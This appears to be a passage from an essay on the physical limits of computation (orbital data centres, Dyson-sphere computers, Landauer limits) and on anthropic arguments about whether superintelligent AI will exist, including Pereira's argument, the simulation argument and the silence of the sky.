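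Musk has described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne. This would add 100 gigawatts annually, enough to power H100s with seven times the computing capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. But each 100 kilowatts would require about 400 square metres of panels and radiators. To stay within a tonne, these could weigh at most about 2.5 kilograms per square metre, even if the rest of the satellite weighed nothing. Rockets currently lift a few thousand tonnes a year into orbit, so the mass launched would have to increase several hundredfold.

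Orbital data centres will probably add little to the world's computation until launches become much cheaper, and they don't make chips more efficient. They matter to the prediction because they could let machine computation keep growing after grids, land or climate limit its growth on Earth.

### Computers around stars

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with orbiting structures that caught nearly all its light. Later writers imagined filling these structures with computers. If these computers used the Sun's whole output at the room-temperature Landauer limit, they could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Multiplying this by 10²⁰ stars and 10¹⁸ seconds (about 30 billion years) gives Bostrom's total of 10⁸⁵ operations.

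Such computers could save energy if they were further from the star. A shell of them at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to be at about 120°C to radiate away all the heat. At four times that distance, its absolute temperature would be half as high and each erasure could take half the energy, but the shell would have to cover 16 times the area.

Bostrom has also cited an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, 100 million times the middle estimate for all life on Earth. If each operation erased one bit, a Jupiter-sized computer running at that rate would have to glow at about 1,100°C to get rid of the heat. No ordinary chip works at that temperature, so its builders would have to spread the computer out or make most of its operations reversible.

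The same problem affects estimates based on the quantum speed limit. In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) imagine a civilisation that reaches a billionth of that limit, or about 10⁴¹ operations a second per kilogram. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, a single kilogram would give off 1,700 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, so such a computer is conceivable only if almost none of its operations erase a bit.

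### Waiting for a colder universe

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that a civilisation might do better to save its energy until the universe is colder, because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin and will keep cooling as the universe expands. They calculated that in the very distant future, the same energy could power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today. They offered this as a possible explanation for why we see no aliens, since advanced civilisations might already exist but be dormant.

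Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that there is no need to wait for space to cool. The argument for waiting assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by releasing heat into the background radiation, but it can also transfer entropy to the many systems in the universe that are now far from their maximum entropy. For example, a gas confined to one half of a container can absorb entropy by spreading into the other half. In principle, using up one bit of order this way can erase one bit in the computer, whatever the temperature of space.

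If the reply is right, the total number of erasures a civilisation can perform depends on how much order it can collect, and waiting doesn't increase that total. If waiting did increase it, the most advanced machines might do almost no computation for over a hundred billion years, and living things could compute more than machines for all that time. The reply removes that reason for delay, though a civilisation could have others.

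### Whether life could expand too

Living things could also use more energy than they do now, for instance if plant breeders or genetic engineers made photosynthesis more efficient. Underground energy could add less, because all the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior totals about 5 × 10¹³ watts, less than photosynthesis already captures.

Moving into space would not by itself put machines ahead of cells in computation, because people who settled there would presumably take plants and microbes with them. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. If life spread through the solar system and captured the same proportion of the Sun's total light as it now captures of the light reaching Earth, it would perform around 2 × 10⁴³ bio-ops a second. Machines that used the Sun's whole output with today's transistors would perform fewer than 10⁴³ transistor switches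 a second.

Chips can work in a vacuum if they have shielding and radiators, while cells need liquid water, a narrow range of temperatures and nutrients such as phosphorus. But microbes copy themselves, and nobody has yet built a chip factory that can. If engineers built computers from molecules like those in cells, machines could gain some of the efficiency of cells, and machine computation would become hard to distinguish from biological computation.

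On Earth, machines and living things may compete for the same land. A solar panel turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity, while photosynthesis captures 1% to 3%, so the panel collects roughly 7 to 20 times as much energy as plants on the same ground. But today's chips use far more energy per event than cells do. Replacing a forest with chips and solar panels would therefore reduce the number of events per second on that land, even though machines' share of the world's total would rise. For chips to perform more events than the forest did, each switch would have to use less than about 10⁻¹⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Ho and colleagues estimate a minimum low enough to make that possible.

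## What our own place among observers suggests

Physics allows machines to do far more computation than all human brains do now. If many of those machines were conscious, they might have nearly all the conscious experience in history, and it would be surprising that we are human. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, uses this to argue that superintelligent AI will probably never exist. His argument relies on the fact that we are human and a rule about what to infer from it, without using any data about chips or algorithms.

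### Emeralds and the self-sampling assumption

The philosopher John Leslie imagined an experiment in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 people receive them several centuries later. Suppose you have one of the emeralds but don't know which century you live in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, 5,000 people win and three lose. It therefore seems reasonable to be about 99.94% confident (5,000/5,003) that you live in the later one.

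*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (Bostrom, 2002) defends a general rule that gives this answer. Under this rule, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Here, that group is everyone with an emerald.

Another of Leslie's examples is closer to Pereira's argument. Experimenters raise three people of one sex and, many centuries later, 5,000 of the other. You are a woman in the experiment, but you don't know which group is female. If everyone guesses that the larger group is their own sex, only three people are wrong, so you should be almost certain that the larger group is female. In the same way, Pereira infers from being human that minds like ours are fairly common.

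However, both of Leslie's groups certainly exist at some time, while superintelligent machines may never exist. Most disagreement about arguments like Pereira's comes from this difference.

### Pereira's argument

Pereira writes about AI++, Chalmers's term for AI far beyond the most intelligent human. His argument has three premises:

1. If people create one AI++, then they or the AI will create many.
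2. If many exist, they will have most of the conscious experience that ever occurs.
3. We should expect our own minds to be fairly typical, so such AIs probably don't have most of it.

He concludes that people will probably not create AI++. The first premise could refer to a single enormous system instead of many, because one system could have just as much experience. We can't tell from the argument what would prevent superintelligence. People might destroy themselves first, or the technology might be much harder to build than it looks.

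Pereira thinks his conclusion also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long should make you less confident that it is at least 10 miles long. But he accepts that human-level AI could still be more than 50% likely.

Animals are a problem for the third premise. Many of them are probably conscious, and they greatly outnumber people, so a random conscious observer on Earth would almost never be human. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. He compares this to measuring the Earth's surface by area, which makes water more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. If there were 100 conscious animals for every person, and each had a hundredth as much experience as a person, half of all experience would be human.

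There is no agreed way to measure the size of a mind. Pereira suggests something like Φ, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how conscious a system is. He admits that human experience might still be a small part of the total. He chose the weighting partly because it makes humans typical, so our supposed typicality isn't independent evidence for it.

### Updating on being human

Suppose it seems equally likely beforehand that AI will dominate conscious experience and that it won't. If it does, humans have one millionth of all experience. If it doesn't, humans have all of it, leaving animals aside. Under self-sampling, the chance of finding yourself human is 10⁻⁶ in the first case and 1 in the second. Bayes' theorem then gives

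*P(AI dominates, given that I am human) = (½ × 10⁻⁶) / (½ × 10⁻⁶ + ½ × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁶*

The probability that AI will dominate falls from one in two to about one in a million. For someone who began 99% sure, it falls to about one in 10,000.

Including animals makes the effect smaller, because they exist in both cases. If animals have 1,000 times as much experience as humans, and AI would have a million times as much as humans, the probability falls only to about one in a thousand. This version of the argument can work even if humans aren't typical, so long as AI would have much more experience than humans and animals combined.

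The result changes if you also accept the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that many observers exist. Before considering that you are human, you multiply the probability of each case by the amount of experience in it. There is a million times as much experience if AI dominates, so the odds become a million to one in favour of AI. But you are also a million times less likely to be human in that case, which brings the odds back to even.

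The two effects cancel whatever the numbers are. If *N* is the total amount of experience in a possible world and *h* is the human part, the weight that world receives is

*prior × N × (h/N) = prior × h*

and *N* has no effect on the answer. Starting from even odds, these are the probabilities that AI dominates:

| AI's share of all experience if it dominates | Self-sampling alone | With self-indication |
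|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 50% |

Even self-sampling alone is strong evidence only against extreme domination by AI. A world in which AI had slightly more than half of all experience would still have a probability of almost a third. The shares of experience also cover all of history, so a century of AI domination would count for little if AI disappeared afterwards.

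### Should we favour worlds with more observers?

The physicist Ken Olum defended the self-indication assumption against the doomsday argument, which uses self-sampling to conclude that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise expect. His paper *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) discusses a case in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Self-sampling alone makes you 99% confident of heads, while adding self-indication leaves you at 50%.

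Olum compares two ways of running this experiment with people from a large pool. If the experimenter chooses all the subjects at random, being chosen is evidence for tails, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then brings your confidence in heads back to 50%. If the experimenter guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands, finding yourself in one of those rooms should make you 99% confident of heads. Olum thinks our existence is more like the random draw, because an experimenter who creates only ten people after heads can't guarantee places to all of the 1,000 people who might exist after tails.

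He also describes a strange consequence of self-sampling. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would cause great damage on Earth without killing everyone. People make a firm plan to colonise space if it explodes, but not otherwise. An explosion would then lead to a huge future population and make us unusually early among all the people who ever live, so self-sampling implies that the star probably won't explode. By the same reasoning, people could apparently protect themselves from an earthquake by promising to build trillions of conscious machines if one happened.

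Self-indication has strange consequences too. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (2002) imagines physicists choosing between two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Self-indication would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, as long as we had given this any chance to begin with.

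In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption* (2003), Bostrom and Ćirković reply to Olum that one can reject both the self-indication assumption and the doomsday argument. Bostrom's way of doing this depends on which observers belong in the reference class.

### Which observers count

Rocks clearly don't belong in the reference class, since nobody could wonder whether they were a rock. Bostrom lists superintelligent computers among possible borderline cases, although he suggests that perhaps no mind is too intelligent to belong. Pereira includes every conscious observer in all of space and time. If the class contained only humans, we could infer nothing from being human about how many AIs there will be.

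Olum uses chimpanzees to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that God flips a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You know you are human. Under self-sampling, you should be almost certain of heads if chimpanzees belong in the reference class, but only 50% confident if they don't. If membership requires an ability to understand philosophical arguments, your confidence in heads depends on whether chimpanzees can understand them.

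Bostrom's *Observation Selection Theory* (2002) proposes that the class can change with what an observer knows. He imagines a machine that tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, it creates two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The men are in the dark at first and can't see their beards until the lights come on. If every moment of every man's experience belongs to one class, a man who sees that his beard is black should give heads a probability of one third. But if the moments in which a man knows his beard is black form a separate class, he should keep the probability at one half.

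People could likewise put moments when someone knows they are human in a separate class from the experiences of AIs. Pereira's argument would then fail even without self-indication. Bostrom argues that this choice isn't entirely arbitrary, because the moments differ in information that matters to the question. But nobody can check by observation which class is right, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of a million.

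Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, thinks the underlying problem has nothing to do with observers. Replacing Leslie's people with green balls, three from one group and 5,000 from another, leaves the probability unchanged. The important detail is how someone selected the ball, which these puzzles usually leave out.

A variation on one of Burock's examples shows why the method of selection matters. A forest contains a pack of either five or ten wolves, with equal probability, and exactly one wolf is white in either case. A guide shows you the white wolf. If the guide picked a wolf at random, the smaller pack is now twice as likely as the larger one. If the guide went looking for the white wolf, you have learned nothing about the pack's size. Nobody picked us from a collection of humans and machines, so we can't determine which case resembles ours by finding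 out how we were picked.

### Would early observers always be wrong?

A prehistoric human could have used similar reasoning to conclude that there would never be billions of people, and would have been wrong. Bostrom replies that a good method can mislead a few people in unusual positions. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90% will be right.

The reply works less well for people deciding whether to accept Pereira's argument. In a world that AI comes to dominate, the method could be right for nearly all observers, because they would be AIs who correctly inferred that AIs were common. But every human who used it would be wrong. If there were as many worlds with dominant AI as without, and each had the same number of humans, half of those humans would be wrong to accept Pereira's conclusion.

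Self-sampling gives the same answer if we know that both kinds of world exist and how common they are. Bostrom considers a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and another million of 200 trillion each. Most people live in the larger civilisations, so before you know your place in history, yours is 1,000 times more likely to be large than small. If you then learn that you are among its first 200 billion people, that factor cancels out, and you are left with the odds you had from ordinary evidence.

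Pereira's argument depends on us not knowing how often civilisations create dominant AI. He accepts that his conclusion is about all intelligent life, not only humans. If we learned that half of all civilisations like ours had created such AI, being human would no longer give us a reason to expect a different future.

Some people object that future observers can't matter now because they don't exist yet. Pereira answers with Leslie's emeralds thought experiment, in which the sensible bet is still on the later century even though its people don't exist during the earlier one. He also points out that physicists use similar reasoning to reject theories in which most observers are brains that form briefly by chance in empty space. These are good reasons to use self-sampling when we don't know which observers we are, but weaker ones when we already know we are human and don't know whether the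 others will ever exist.

### If the machines aren't conscious

Unconscious machines wouldn't be observers, so Pereira's argument would give no reason to doubt that they will do most of the world's computation. Searle's Chinese Room is one possible reason to think digital computers can't be conscious. In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, and his written answers make sense to people outside. Searle argued that a computer likewise manipulates symbols without understanding them.

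Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, yet a whole brain does. He adds that even if Searle is right about digital computers, engineers might build a conscious AI that works more like a brain. But even then, the digital chips in today's data centres could still do most of the world's computation without being conscious.

Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, argue that we probably can't establish whether any AI system is conscious. This uncertainty greatly weakens Pereira's conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will dominate, and that if it does, it is equally likely to be conscious or unconscious. Self-sampling almost eliminates the conscious case. That leaves weights of 25% for unconscious dominant AI and 50% for no dominant AI, so the chance that AI dominates falls only to one third. Being human would then be much stronger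 evidence that dominant AI would be unconscious than that AI will never dominate.

Even if superintelligent AI were conscious, its share of experience could be very different from its share of computation. If it ran on one chip in a thousand while unconscious simulations ran on the rest, it would do only 0.1% of machine computation but might have most of the experience. Pereira's argument would then be evidence against such a world, but it wouldn't apply to one in which unconscious superintelligent systems did nearly all the computation.

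### The simulation argument

Future computers might also run many minds like ours. Pereira discusses this as an objection to his first premise, because simulated people could keep human-like experience common. He replies that a computer can't simulate a universe as complex as its own in real time, since it would have to simulate itself too. But simulating many human minds requires much less detail than simulating a universe that complex.

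*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that simulating the mental history of humanity would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. If 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain gives about 1.6 × 10³⁵ operations, within this range. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need more than 100,000 years at peak speed to perform that many operations. A planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations a second would need at most a millionth of a second.

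Bostrom then calculates the fraction of people with human-like experiences who live in simulations:

*f = pqn / (pqn + 1)*

Here *p* is the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to build such computers, *q* is the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and *n* is the average number of simulations each of the interested ones runs. If *p* and *q* are each 1% and *n* is a million, there are 100 simulated histories for every real one, and about 99% of people are simulated. Since *n* could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

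1. Almost no civilisations like ours reach that stage.
2. Almost none of those that reach it run many such simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Bostrom relies on a weaker rule than self-sampling, one that applies only when we have no information about which group we belong to. We know that we are human, but a simulated person could have the same evidence about the world as we do.

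Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard object that Bostrom underestimates how much computation it would take to simulate people's surroundings. He expects the amount to be small partly because human senses take in only about 10⁸ bits a second. They reply that working out the right bits could still be very hard, just as chess is hard to solve although a game has only three possible results.

The cost rises further if the simulated people build powerful computers and run simulations of their own, because the real computer has to do all of that work too. Suppose that, ignoring surroundings and other losses, there is enough computing power to simulate *x* people for every real one. If *e* is the number of simulated operations the computer gets from each physical operation, the researchers' assumptions imply that

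*simulated people per real person ≤ xe / (1 + x)*

This is always less than *e*, however large *x* is. If each simulated operation takes ten physical ones, the first level of simulation would have less than one simulated person for every ten real people. Even counting simulations within simulations, more than 90% of all people would be real.

This is a strong objection if simulated civilisations can go on to develop the same technology as the real one. It is much weaker against simulations of history up to the present, because simulators could avoid most of the computation by stopping there. Simulating every transistor switch in today's AI chips would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations a second, which a planet-sized computer could easily do.

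Bostrom assumes that enormous amounts of computation are physically possible, so his argument can't show that anyone will build the computers. If we do live in a simulation, machines somewhere already do the work we attribute to our brains, but we can't infer from that what share of our world's computation AI will do. Simulating people like us also wouldn't count as superintelligent computation.

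### The silent sky

Other civilisations could provide more direct evidence, since some might be much older than ours. The historian of science Steven Dick argued in 2003 that long-lived civilisations would probably replace biological intelligence with artificial intelligence, because they would keep improving intelligence whenever they could. If so, most intelligence in the universe might already be "postbiological". Dick's view conflicts with Pereira's conclusion, but he based it on reasoning about how cultures develop, without observations of such civilisations.

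Astronomers have found no sign of machine civilisations. Infrared telescopes might detect the waste heat of computers built around stars. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported on a search of about 100,000 galaxies that were bright in the infrared. They found none in which a civilisation appeared to be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat.

This is evidence against a universe full of galaxy-sized computers of that kind, but it doesn't show why they are missing. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, civilisations may die out or choose not to expand, or their machines may be dormant until the universe is colder. AI that destroyed its creators would not by itself explain why we see none, because the AI could still expand and become visible.

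Our location also affects what we can see. In 2021 Robin Hanson and colleagues modelled "loud" civilisations, which spread at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Anyone at our stage must therefore live outside those regions, even if the regions fill much of the universe. The researchers estimated that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. But they chose the expansion speed partly to explain why we see none, so the lack of sightings isn't independent evidence for their estimate.

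The faster a civilisation spreads towards us, the less time we would have to see it before it arrived. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilisation that starts a billion light years away takes a billion years to reach us. If the civilisation spreads at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have only about ten million years.

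Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suggest another explanation for the silence. If we live in a simulation, its designers may have saved computation by simulating distant stars too crudely for life to arise there. They call this perhaps the most convincing argument that we are simulated. But if life is rare, that would explain the silence without any simulators.

Our failure to find signs of alien civilisations is even weaker evidence about how much computation machines will do on Earth. Chips running on 1% of the sunlight our planet absorbs could do far more computation than all human brains combined, yet their waste heat would be about three trillionths of the Sun's output. Our current telescopes could not detect similar data centres around another star.
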